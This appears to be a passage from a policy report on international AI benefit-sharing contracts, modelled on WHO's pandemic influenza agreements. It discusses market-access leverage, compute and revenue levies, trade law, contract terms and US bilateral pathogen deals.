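If the developer sees only an even chance that the states would shut it out, the limit falls from 6 to 3.

The margin has to be the profit that the developer would lose by leaving India. Training a model costs the same whether or not the company sells it there, so only the cost of serving Indian customers counts against Indian revenue. A developer that loses money overall can therefore still have a good reason to stay. But a developer that is short of computing power could use the capacity freed by leaving to serve customers elsewhere. If that replaced half of the lost profit, the limit of 6 would also fall to 3.

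A promise like the vaccine makers' would exceed these limits if a developer had to deliver on it all the time. At a 30% margin, a developer spends 70 to serve customers who pay 100. Giving away another tenth of the service would cost 7, more than the 6 at stake. Vaccine makers can promise a tenth of their output partly because they expect to deliver it only in a pandemic.

A fine alone wouldn't get a developer to comply with a costly duty either. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or 3 in this example, so a developer facing duties that cost 5 would save money by paying one fine a year. It would have to take the duties seriously if the EU could also stop its sales.

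The size of the coalition matters much less if the contract charges a percentage of local sales. At a 30% margin, any rate below 30% leaves the developer some profit, even in a single small country. But the developer can raise its local prices, and the country's own customers then pay much of the charge. A coalition can get benefits out of the developer's worldwide business only if its members account for a large share of that business.

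#### Revenue and users by region

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what such a coalition could ask for. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on the company's IPO documents, puts the share of 2025 revenue from outside the United States at about a third. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates annualized revenue of $80 billion by the end of October 2026. If the foreign share hasn't changed, sales abroad are about $27 billion a year. A coalition whose markets made up half of those sales would account for about $13 billion, a sixth of total revenue. At an assumed margin of 30%, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion a year in profit by leaving those markets.

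This is probably too high for a coalition of poorer countries. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude models was outside the United States in September 2025. Yet subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of that year's revenue. Most of the rest came from businesses that build on the models, and American customers accounted for two thirds of total revenue. Counting users therefore exaggerates how much revenue a coalition can threaten to take away.

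India is the clearest case of a country that could set conditions on access to its market. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes it as OpenAI's second-largest market and a key growth market for Google, and suggests that it might use this to demand benefits on its own terms. But in August 2025 OpenAI introduced a special subscription there for 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and a few months later it offered new subscribers a free year, so India's share of its revenue is probably far below its share of users.

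OpenAI presumably accepts low prices in India because it expects Indians to spend more later, which gives India more leverage than it would have from OpenAI's current revenue there alone. In the example, suppose that sales in the coalition will double from 20 to 40 next year and stay there. A developer with duties costing 10 a year would lose 4 in the first year and make 2 in each later year, breaking even in the third. If it left and later tried to return, its customers might have switched to a rival.

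Anthropic made about 47% of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. If a contract covered only direct sales, a developer could avoid it by selling through a cloud company. A state could instead bar cloud companies from offering any model whose developer hadn't signed the contract. Amazon and Google have more to lose than the developer because they have other business to protect in most countries.

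### How developers and their governments could respond

#### Withdrawal and delay

Companies have made this choice before. In 2023 Canada passed a law that required the largest online platforms to pay publishers for news. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. They responded differently because news mattered more to a search engine than to a social network. Meta kept its Canadian users and advertisers because it could remove the part of its service that the law covered.

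OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. These changes cost OpenAI little, so the case shows only that one medium-sized country can obtain an inexpensive concession.

A developer might also keep selling its old models in the coalition and release new ones elsewhere. Meta said in 2024 that it would keep its next models for images and text out of the EU because of unpredictable regulation. If the contract covered only new models, a developer could refuse to sign and lose only the extra profit from newer models. The condition should therefore apply to every model on sale, with some time for companies to sign. Even then, a coalition government would have to accept that its businesses might work for months with worse tools than their competitors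 abroad.

#### Retaliation by the home state

A home state can punish a coalition even if its companies would rather not fight the coalition themselves. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

Smaller economies have withdrawn similar measures under American pressure. Canada dropped its 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. India removed its 6% levy on foreign companies' online advertising sales in April 2025, while it was trying to avoid American tariffs. India exported about $87 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra 5% tariff on those goods would come to over $4 billion, as much as the whole coalition could get from Anthropic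 in the estimate above.

This is the most serious weakness of a market condition, because a developer that expects its government to step in will estimate p as close to zero. A large coalition would be harder to punish, but the United States could offer members exemptions one at a time. If a member accounting for 5 of the coalition's 20 in revenue accepted an exemption, the profit at stake would fall from 6 to 4.5. A duty costing 5 would then exceed that profit, and the remaining members would also lose their benefits.

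#### Trade law

A developer's home state could also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trager and colleagues argue that import controls on unsafe AI are probably lawful. WTO rules allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, if they don't discriminate arbitrarily between countries. Panels decide whether a measure is necessary by looking at how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

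A benefit-sharing contract would have more trouble passing this test than a safety standard would. A state would have to explain how free AI services for other countries protect anyone's life or health, and the complainant could argue that an ordinary tax would be a milder measure. The state's case would be easier if the promised benefits themselves protected life or health, for example by helping to detect epidemics. Offering domestic and foreign developers the same terms would also help.

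A scheme could provoke tariffs even if it is lawful. An unlawful scheme might last for years, because a state that loses a WTO case can suspend the result by appealing to a body that has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

#### Models that nobody sells

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. The European Commission explains that the AI Act covers models a company places on the market free of charge. But if the company has no office or paying customers in the coalition, it loses no revenue from a ban, and a fine may be impossible to collect. Users can download the files from a website abroad and keep running them indefinitely.

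A regime could put the duty on companies, such as Amazon and Google, that run models with published weights for paying customers. It would then get nothing from a business that ran the models on its own computers. The regime might also treat free weights as a benefit already, and let developers meet part of the contract by publishing them. Countries without data centres would gain less from this, because they would still have to pay for the computing power to run the models.

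Freely available models also make it easier for states to deny a developer access to their markets. The best of them are only a few months behind the best closed models, so a country that shut out a non-signer could offer its businesses a reasonable substitute. These free models make the market less valuable to developers that sell access to their models, since customers who can download a free model won't pay much more for a slightly better one.

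## Writing the standard contract

The influenza contract is short. WHO's model text for the SMTA2 fits on four pages, and eight of its articles consist entirely of the words "To be agreed by the parties". WHO settles those terms with each company. An AI regime could start from the same outline, whichever input it controls:

| Term | SMTA2 | A possible AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | WHO and anyone who receives the viruses | A body acting for the regime, and the developer's whole corporate group |
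| Input | Flu viruses with pandemic potential | Chips, compute, data or permission to sell |
| Regime's duties | To be agreed | To supply every signatory on equal terms |
| Company's duties | Commitments that it picks from a list | A yearly payment, and a reserve of compute for emergencies |
| Amount | At least 10% of pandemic production, negotiable from 5% to 20% | A percentage of revenue and of computing capacity |
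| Timetable | WHO decides, after consulting its advisers and the company | Fixed dates for payments, and an outside body that calls on the reserve |
| Onward transfer | Only to others that have signed | The same, extended to trained models |
| Liability, duration, termination | To be agreed | Fixed in advance |

A regime could fix all of these terms before it approaches any developer, or fix a few and negotiate the rest. WHO's member states have spent the past year arguing over the same choice.

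### Fixed terms or negotiated ones

On 2 December 2025 the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 mostly developing countries, put three draft standard contracts before the PABS negotiators in Geneva. The two groups represented more than 80 states with about three quarters of the world's population, according to *Will PABS Bureau Sideline South’s Proposals for Standard Contracts?* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026). One draft covers users of genetic sequences, which the SMTA2 leaves out. China belongs to the Group for Equity, so it has backed the kind of contract for vaccine makers that Chinese developers would be asked to sign under an AI regime.

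The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to contracts that would apply in full to every user from the start of research, even if no product resulted. They argued that such contracts could slow research, burden small companies and drive scientists and firms to work outside WHO's system (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament that such a "transactional approach" was badly suited to getting results (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

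Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, who write for an advocacy group that sides with the developing countries, reply that scientists sign standard agreements all the time. The US National Institutes of Health has had one for biological materials since 1995, and the GISAID sequence database admits only users who accept its terms. Speaking for the Group for Equity in September, Indonesia said, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

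The agreements that scientists routinely sign are weaker evidence than they seem, because most govern how a researcher may use a sample and whom to credit, and few require a share of a future product. But the SMTA2 easily answers the EU's worry about early research, since a university has to sign it but owes nothing. Start-ups are harder. A start-up may design a vaccine and sell the rights without making a dose, and the negotiators disagree about whether it should owe what a manufacturer owes.

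The developing countries also refused to leave the contracts for later. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan expect that once states begin to ratify the Pandemic Agreement, the EU will be close to getting the disease surveillance it wants and will have little reason to finish the contracts.

These countries have since got part of what they wanted. On 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year and extended their task to "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". In July the Africa Group and the EU each presented a model of the whole system that included binding contracts. In the Africa Group's model, countries keep control of the pathogen data and a manufacturer signs a contract before it sees any. The EU's model retains open databases, so a company could apparently use some of the data without signing. According to Buder, states also disagree about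 whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms from which WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer.

The September round brought the two sides closer on some points but produced no consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). When talks resumed on 2 November, Algeria, speaking for the African states, repeated that access and benefit-sharing were "two inseparable pillars" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the negotiators they did not need to design a perfect system. The round ended on 13 November with the annex still unfinished.

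An AI regime would probably do badly if it negotiated with each developer separately, even with only a handful of them. A developer knows its own costs far better than a group of governments does, and every developer would ask for any concession a rival had won. WHO negotiated separately with vaccine makers and ended up with about half of what its menu of commitments suggests. With fixed amounts, each developer also knows that its competitors carry the same burden.

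A fixed text goes out of date. Members of the seed treaty have failed to revise their standard contract in 12 years of talks, and an AI contract could be outdated within two years. A sensible compromise would be to fix the kind and size of what developers owe, leave practical matters such as delivery to an annex for each company, and set a date for reviewing the amounts.

### Who signs, and what they get for it

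WHO could sign contracts with vaccine makers because it was already a legal person, with staff to negotiate and a procedure for distributing doses. A group of states would first have to decide who signs on its behalf. It could create a new organisation, which takes years, or appoint an existing one. If developers are to provide compute as well as money, that organisation would also need engineers who can decide whose work to run on the compute.

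According to *WHO: Europe continues to defy emerging consensus on PABS* (Ramakrishnan and Shashikant, 2025), the officials who chair the PABS talks circulated a table that sorts users into three groups by what they do. Manufacturers would owe doses. Companies that only develop products would choose from options such as licences, joint research and payments. Laboratories and universities would mainly share their analysis and credit the scientists who supplied the pathogen. Developing countries called the distinction between developers and manufacturers false, because the developer often holds the patents and can start manufacturing whenever it likes.

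AI has a similar division between the company that trains a model and the cloud company that runs it for customers. A contract should put the main duty on the company that trains the model, since there are few such companies and they decide what happens to it. The regime could spare start-ups by setting a threshold below which a developer has no duties. A revenue threshold is easy to check but misses a well-funded company that trains models for years before it sells anything. A training-compute threshold would catch that company early. Small developers should still sign, so that their duties begin automatically when they cross the threshold.

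If the input is chips, the clause defining it needs regular updating. A definition of "advanced" based on the best chips of 2022 would now cover hardware that no frontier developer would choose to buy. The contract could refer to a list the regime revises each year. Permission to sell is easier to define, because it can cover every model the developer offers.

The SMTA2 leaves WHO's duties blank. Vaccine makers can accept that because the Framework already directs the laboratories to supply viruses without favouring anyone. An AI developer would have no such assurance, and under the signing rule an input is worth less if it may never arrive. The regime should promise to supply signatories on equal terms, add no conditions during the contract and suspend the developer's duties if a member state blocks delivery.

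The law firm Covington (2026), which advises drug companies on the PABS talks, notes that states haven't settled whether a company must sign when it receives a sample, files a patent or applies to sell a product. According to the Third World Network, Zimbabwe explained in December 2025 that the developing countries' plan wouldn't force any company to join, but companies would have to accept the contract to get access.

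One draft from the same month would instead have bound any user that sought approval to sell, permission to import, a public contract or public funding. Some states disliked the delay, since by then the company would have had the pathogen for years. For AI, public contracts are a useful addition to the list. If a government refuses to buy from a developer that hasn't signed, private users can still use the service. That makes the refusal easier to carry out than a ban on all sales, though it threatens much less revenue.

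### What a developer could hand over

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of benefit. A developer can share the resources for building AI, such as compute, data, skilled staff and knowledge of its methods. It can also give access to its finished models or pay money.

#### Compute

Compute is the benefit most like a vaccine dose. An hour of chip time given to a Kenyan hospital can't also serve a paying customer, just as a donated dose can't go to anyone else. A tenth of a developer's compute is therefore a real quantity that an auditor can measure, and it grows as the developer grows. Dennis and colleagues add that recipients can use compute to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application, and that a developer supplying it through the cloud can increase, reduce or withdraw it as needed.

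Compute is less convenient than vaccine in other ways. Recipients can't use it without software and someone who knows how to run it. They can't store it either, so they lose whatever they don't use that day. A developer could also fill its quota with its oldest chips, so the contract should measure the share in processing power and require roughly the mix of chips that the developer uses itself.

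#### Access to models

A tenth of production has no equivalent for an AI model, because the same trained model can serve one person or a hundred million. The scarce resource is the compute to run it. A promise of access that specifies no quantity may cost the developer nothing. It may also give recipients little they don't already have, since Dennis and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama were already available in most countries. A useful access clause would have to specify an amount of use, a price and how soon after release recipients get each new model.

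Unlike vaccine, access to AI can also be used to do harm. The same model might help one user design a medicine and another break into a hospital's computers. Dennis and colleagues count the spread of dangerous capabilities among the main risks of sharing AI's benefits. The severity of this risk depends on the form of access. If people use a model through the developer's app, or through an interface that lets other software send it requests, the developer can block dangerous requests and close accounts. If the developer hands over the model's weights, it can do neither, and recipients can remove the safeguards and pass copies on. A contract could require access through the developer's app or interface by default, and require weights only where the model is no more capable than those anyone can already download.

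Developers will want the right to hold back a model they consider too dangerous, and a regime can hardly refuse. But a developer could use that right to save money. The contract could require a developer that holds back a model to hold it back from comparable paying customers as well, or to make up the difference in compute or cash.

Shared compute carries some of the same risk, because a recipient could use it to run a freely downloadable model without safeguards. The developer can at least check who its users are and cut them off. But Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states or companies could use benefits to pressure countries that have come to depend on them. The contract should therefore list the grounds for cutting off a recipient and let the regime's organisation review each case.

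#### Money

Money avoids most of these problems and reaches people the other benefits can't. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Free models would do little for people without reliable access, but cash could pay for electricity, phone masts or clinics.

A budget for renting chips may not secure enough of them in a shortage. COVAX, the scheme set up to buy COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, had raised billions of dollars by 2021 but could not get enough doses, because richer countries had ordered first and India had stopped exports. If an emergency makes compute scarce, a country with a claim on a developer's chips will be better off than one with only the money to rent them.

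#### Who chooses

If AI developers could choose which benefits to provide from a list, as vaccine makers can, most would probably offer access to their models, valued at their own list prices, and keep their training methods to themselves. A regime could instead require one benefit from every developer and allow a choice only over a smaller second one, such as training engineers. But a country may gain little from that training if the engineers then leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there.

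The SMTA2 also lists nine further measures that every signatory should "consider contributing" to, "as appropriate". An AI contract could omit such a list, because nobody can enforce it and it lets a company appear to have promised more than it has.

### Standing and triggered obligations

A standing obligation, such as a yearly payment, applies throughout the contract, while a triggered obligation begins only when a stated event occurs. The influenza system uses both kinds, with partnership contributions as standing obligations and vaccine pledges as triggered ones.

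The PABS drafts add a level in between. As Covington describes them, a manufacturer would allocate up to 20% of its production to WHO in a pandemic, offer priority supplies at affordable prices in a lesser international emergency, and make annual payments whether or not there is an emergency. In some drafts, those payments are 1% to 1.5%. Lesser emergencies are much more frequent than pandemics, and WHO declared one in May 2026 over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Other benefits in the chairs' table, such as licences, had "No specified timeframe", and developing countries complained that nobody could tell when they would arrive.

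Companies will promise far more if they expect to pay only rarely, and the best-known proposal for AI relies on this. In O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, a developer promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous by the standards of the world economy. The amount depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of world output:

| Profit as a share of world output | Owed on the profit within this band |
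|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The bands work like income tax brackets. A developer whose profit came to 2% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, then 1% of the next 0.9% and 20% of the last 1%:

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.209% of world output

That is about a tenth of its profit. The higher rate applies only to the profit within its band, so a company always keeps more by earning more and has no reason to stop just short of a threshold.

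World output is now around $120 trillion, so payments would begin at a yearly profit of about $120 billion. Using 2018 profits, O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco had passed the threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since passed it too and would owe a few hundred million dollars. Anthropic would owe nothing even if all of its $80 billion in annualized revenue were profit. The 20% rate starts at a profit of about $1.2 trillion, which no company has come near.

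O'Keefe and colleagues included the small early payments deliberately. These payments let a company and the organisation receiving its money practise while little is at stake, and they make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. A regime could likewise use a small part of a compute reserve every year so that everyone knows the arrangement works.

A profit threshold suits a fund for a world in which AI has made a few companies vastly rich, but it does much less for countries that want help now. Standing obligations make more sense in an AI contract than in a vaccine contract, because a translation service or a tutor is useful every day, while a pandemic vaccine is useful only around a pandemic. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* that the benefits under discussion in the PABS talks, too, must not be confined to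 pandemics.

#### Who declares the trigger

Someone has to decide whether a trigger event has happened. For a profit threshold, accountants decide, which leaves little to political judgment, but a company can hold down its reported profit by spending more or by booking profit in an affiliate. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the whole group's profits. They also consider using stock market value, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders, though a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

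Whether an emergency exists is more open to dispute. In the influenza system, WHO both declares the pandemic and receives the doses, which can expose even a careful organisation to suspicion. Several European governments had contracts for pandemic vaccine that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic in 2009, and a committee of the Council of Europe's assembly later accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. Outside experts whom WHO asked to review its conduct found no evidence of wrongdoing.

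An AI regime could avoid this by relying on someone else to declare emergencies. For an epidemic it could use WHO's declaration, since WHO would gain nothing from a developer's compute unless the regime assigned it some. No international body has the same authority to declare other kinds of emergency, such as a cyberattack on a country's hospitals, so the regime would need a small panel whose members both it and the developers accept. The contract should require the panel to decide within days and limit each declaration to a few months unless the panel renews it. The time limit matters because a developer can plan for losing its reserve for a quarter more easily than for a loss that may be permanent.

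### What three promises would cost one developer

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year and runs a million chips. Each chip costs $20,000 a year, of which $3,000 is electricity and other running costs and $17,000 is rent or wear, which the developer incurs whether or not the chip is busy. In a slack year, 700,000 chips serve customers, 200,000 do research and 100,000 are idle. In a surge, every chip is busy and the price of renting another doubles to $40,000 a year.

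The developer has promised recipients a tenth of its capacity, or 100,000 chips. In a year when demand is slack, it can give them idle chips and pay only the running costs of $0.3 billion, although recipients would have paid $2 billion to rent those chips at $20,000 each. If demand surges all year, the developer has to rent replacements for $4 billion, about 13 times what it pays in a slack year.

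A levy of 1% of revenue costs $0.2 billion in the slack year and slightly more in the surge, when sales are higher.

Free use of the developer's models is the hardest promise to value. A developer might offer free use that would sell for $1 billion at list price. If serving customers costs it 70 cents per dollar of sales, the offer is worth $0.7 billion at average cost, or the work of 35,000 chips. Providing it would cost only about $0.1 billion in a slack year, when those chips would be idle anyway, but $1.4 billion in a surge.

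| Promise | Cost in a slack year | Cost in a surge year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of capacity, fully used | $0.3 billion | $4 billion |
| 1% of revenue | $0.2 billion | Slightly over $0.2 billion |
| Model use with a list price of $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.4 billion |

A contract should state free use in quantities, such as the amount of text processed by a model of a given quality or the chip-hours needed to provide it. If it stated free use in dollars at list price, the developer could truthfully announce a $1 billion gift that cost it $100 million. The developer also sets the list price, so it could double the price and meet the same commitment with half as much free use.

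Letting the regime use idle chips is a good bargain for both sides. The contract could give the regime standing use of them but let the developer take them back when paying customers return. It could also guarantee the regime a share for declared emergencies. That guaranteed share need not be expensive at signing. If a year-long surge has a one-in-twenty chance of happening in any year and the panel uses the guaranteed share only then, the expected cost is $0.2 billion a year, the same as the levy.

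Together, the levy and the emergency reserve would cost a developer $0.4 billion a year. If refusing to sign raised the price of its compute by 2%, it would lose the same amount, 2% of $20 billion. The developer would then have no financial reason to sign. To make signing cheaper than refusing, the regime should halve both duties or impose only one.

### Passing the input on

Under the SMTA2, a company may pass a virus only to someone who has also signed, and must report the transfer to WHO. WHO's director-general can allow a transfer before the recipient signs in exceptional circumstances. Signatories may exchange viruses freely with one another, which makes the contract more valuable to each company as more of them sign. An AI contract could copy this rule by letting signatories rent chips to one another without asking permission.

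The flow-down clause would be simple for chips and rented compute, since the developer could resell or sublet them only to another signatory. But a developer could also train a model on chips it received under the contract and sell the weights, which may be worth more than the hardware, to a company that hasn't signed. The buyer would then have a frontier model without needing the compute to train it. A clause that covered only chips would not prevent this, much as the SMTA2 originally did not cover manufacturers that had another laboratory do the work.

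A regime could extend the clause to anyone who receives a model trained with the input. This would close the gap but would also bind thousands of ordinary businesses that adapt a model for their own use. A more practical rule would require a signature only from buyers that receive the weights and either sell access to the model or train new models from it. The clause should also bind whoever buys the developer. No such clause can bind everyone who downloads openly published weights, so the drafters must decide at the outset whether publication counts as a benefit or a breach.

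### The terms WHO left blank

WHO could leave liability, warranties, duration, termination, unforeseen events and governing law to each negotiation partly because vaccine makers and their lawyers knew the usual terms. Few such terms exist for AI, and leaving some of these points open could undo the contract's main promise.

Liability is the contract term most likely to delay delivery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, manufacturers would not ship vaccines to many countries until governments had agreed to cover claims over side effects, and COVAX had to set up a compensation scheme. A developer that gives a free medical model to thirty health ministries will worry about similar claims. The contract could make the developer liable for the same faults that its paying customers could claim for, and make each ministry responsible for how it uses the model.

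A warranty would state how reliable the benefit must be. Without one, a developer could give recipients only the capacity left over at night. The simplest rule would give them the same speed and reliability as paying customers of a named service.

Most commercial contracts include a clause that excuses a party that fails to perform because of events beyond its control. In a contract for an emergency reserve, this clause could cancel the developer's duty just as it begins, because a surge in demand or a shortage of chips might count as such an event. The contract should rule out both as excuses. An order from the developer's home state is harder to exclude, because no contract can oblige a company to break the law.

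How long the contract should last depends on the input the developer receives. If developers need new chips every year, a term of three to five years with automatic renewal is long enough, because a developer that leaves also loses its next delivery. If the input is a set of health records that the developer can copy once, the regime needs a much longer term, or duties that continue after the contract ends for as long as the developer sells anything built with the records. The notice period for termination should be at least a year, because a developer that could leave on 30 days' notice would have a strong reason to leave when an emergency seemed likely. Any duty that has already begun should continue after the contract ends.

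## Bringing governments and developers to sign

Once the contract is written, governments still have to sign an agreement to offer it and to withhold the input from companies that refuse it, and developers have to sign the contract itself. A developer has little reason to sign until it believes the governments will follow through.

### Treaty, statute and contract

A treaty binds the states that join it and usually imposes no duties on companies. For a treaty to bind OpenAI, the United States would have to join it and then, in most cases, pass a law requiring OpenAI to comply. The only other way to bind the company is for it to sign a contract itself.

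| | Who has to agree | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments, and often their parliaments | States | Developers owe nothing until their home state acts |
| Home-state statute | One legislature | Every developer under its law | A later legislature can repeal it |
| Contract | The regime and the developer | The developer that signs | The developer can refuse |

The treaty route is slow in the United States, the country that matters most, because the Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. In 1993 the United States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity, where access and benefit-sharing began, but the Senate has never approved it.

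Most plans for international AI rules still rely on home states. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) thinks governments are too protective of their AI industries to let an international body regulate them directly. Governments could instead agree on common standards and write them into their own laws, as they do with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. Member states and outside experts would then check each member's laws.

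A regime can bind developers by contract without legislation. It can also use the same text for American and Chinese developers, whose governments are unlikely to pass the same law.

A home state that is willing to legislate can bind every developer under its law, including those that would refuse a contract, without offering an input in return. Congress, for example, could tax American developers 1% of their revenue to finance a fund for poorer countries. A contract is therefore most useful when the home state won't require benefit-sharing but will tolerate it. A hostile home state can stop its companies from signing, or override the contract afterwards.

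Even a government willing to pass a statute might also want a contract, because its successor can repeal the statute. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on why the United States might share AI's benefits, predicts that other states will doubt that American promises will last. To reassure them, it suggests formal treaties, outside oversight and valuable assets held in escrow. A contract between a developer and an international body could also help, because the body's claim wouldn't lapse when the government changes.

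### Why the holders would spend their leverage on others

Indonesia had flu viruses to bargain with, but most countries that want a share of AI's benefits control little except their own markets. A regime based on chips would need the countries that control the chips, which are mostly the developers' home states or their allies, to use their leverage on behalf of other countries.

#### Paying for safety with benefits

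O'Keefe answers that the holders would get safety in return. Under Chips for Peace, member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer countries, and stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of the safety rules, and the threat of losing access to chips and data centres would keep members to the agreement. Recipients would help decide what they got, which might be cash, subsidised use of models or reserved compute.

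Belfield proposes a similar bargain about imports, the Secure Chips Agreement. A country could buy large quantities of the most advanced chips only if a new International AI Agency had found it compliant with common safeguards. The proposal follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports if the importing state doesn't accept international safeguards. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough to start the agreement. Belfield expects them to take part because they would fear unsafe systems built elsewhere and wouldn't want a lightly regulated "compute haven" to undercut their own companies.

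Both plans rely on the holders' self-interest, which makes them more plausible than plans that rely on generosity. But they support benefit-sharing less than they seem to. A country with no frontier developer and few chips gives up almost nothing by promising to regulate frontier AI, so the promise isn't worth much to Washington. And if the holders can refuse to sell a country chips, they can demand the promise without sharing benefits in return. In Belfield's plan, the agency would promote benefit-sharing as well as safety, but access to chips is already a strong incentive to join.

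The holders have more reason to pay countries that could host large data centres or resell chips, which are more likely to be places like the United Arab Emirates than the world's poorest countries. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging for the poorest countries either. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South think the International Atomic Energy Agency's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short of their promises.

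The bargain would make more sense for the holders if dangerous models needed fewer chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, sees some risk that better algorithms could eventually erase a coalition's advantage in compute. The holders would then need many more countries to cooperate. The team's plan offers members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and technical help for lower-income countries. But if developers needed fewer chips, a threat to withhold chips would put less pressure on them to sign a contract.

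O'Keefe also worries that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the compute or model weights it had received. The donor could avoid this by providing access it can switch off, but such access is worth less to the recipient because the recipient could lose it.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. If the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced systems, money and free services probably wouldn't be enough, and China might ask for a say in how the United States used its own systems. A developer can't promise such a say in a contract, but it can promise compute and cash, which might be enough to secure modest concessions from smaller states.

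#### Influence, markets and Chinese competition

The US government already has commercial and diplomatic reasons to spread American AI. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended supporting access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to make the United States the "AI partner of choice" and partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier compute. A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) on replacing the AI Diffusion Rule recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states" and warned that too much control would cut American companies off from major foreign markets.

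Competition from China gives the United States another reason to make its offer attractive. O'Keefe expects that Chips for Peace would have to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. Countries that dislike the American offer can also use freely downloadable Chinese models instead. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI benefit-sharing under this rivalry to foreign aid, and fear that it will leave poorer countries dependent on one of the two powers.

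These motives could lead to a lot of sharing, but they don't favour a common contract. A donor gains influence by choosing who gets the benefits and by being able to withdraw them, and it would have to give up both powers if an international body distributed the benefits by need. American developers would also object to a burden that their Chinese rivals didn't share. A donor that wants influence will usually prefer to make separate deals with the countries it cares about, as the United States has done with pathogen samples.

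### How side deals drain a pool

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025. That September, his administration published a strategy to negotiate health aid with one country at a time. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes each deal as a plan for 2026 to 2030 under which American aid falls and the partner country promises to spend more of its own money on health. By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed one, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*.

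Some of these countries also signed a separate agreement to give the United States pathogen samples. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* counts at least eleven, all in Africa, and compares seven of the texts. They keep most of the language of the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), which has these main terms:

- The country starts sending samples and data within five days of an American request.
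- The US government may pass them to as many as ten American companies or institutions.
- If a product comes "primarily" from the country's samples, the country's requests rank just behind American domestic needs, and the United States tries to supply it at no more than the price it pays itself.
- The country's membership of any multilateral benefit-sharing system must not interfere with the agreement.
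- A country that fails to share samples could lose aid.

The model agreement lasts 25 years, but the aid runs only until 2030, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens*. If the country ends the agreement, the United States can keep using the samples it already has.

The benefits are much weaker than under WHO's influenza contracts. The companies that receive the samples promise the country nothing. The American promise depends on available funds, and the two governments can settle disputes only by talking to each other. Public Citizen also notes that many vaccines combine material from several sources, so the United States could argue that none of them came "primarily" from one country.

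Some governments negotiated better terms. The United States promised Uganda that it would "facilitate access proportional to country needs". The US government will tell Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda when it shares their samples with others, though their agreements no longer limit the number of recipients to ten.

The health deals do not stop African countries from also sending samples to WHO, according to the South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025). But WHO could receive every sample and still lose leverage, because a company that gets a pathogen from the US government doesn't need to accept WHO's contract to obtain it. In the signing rule, the deals raise A for every company that the US government might choose as a recipient. American gene banks have a similar effect on the seed treaty.

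Public Citizen suggests that African countries could limit the damage by always sharing through common databases. The model agreement seems to allow this only when the United States asks for it, and only for sequence data, so the countries would probably need American consent.

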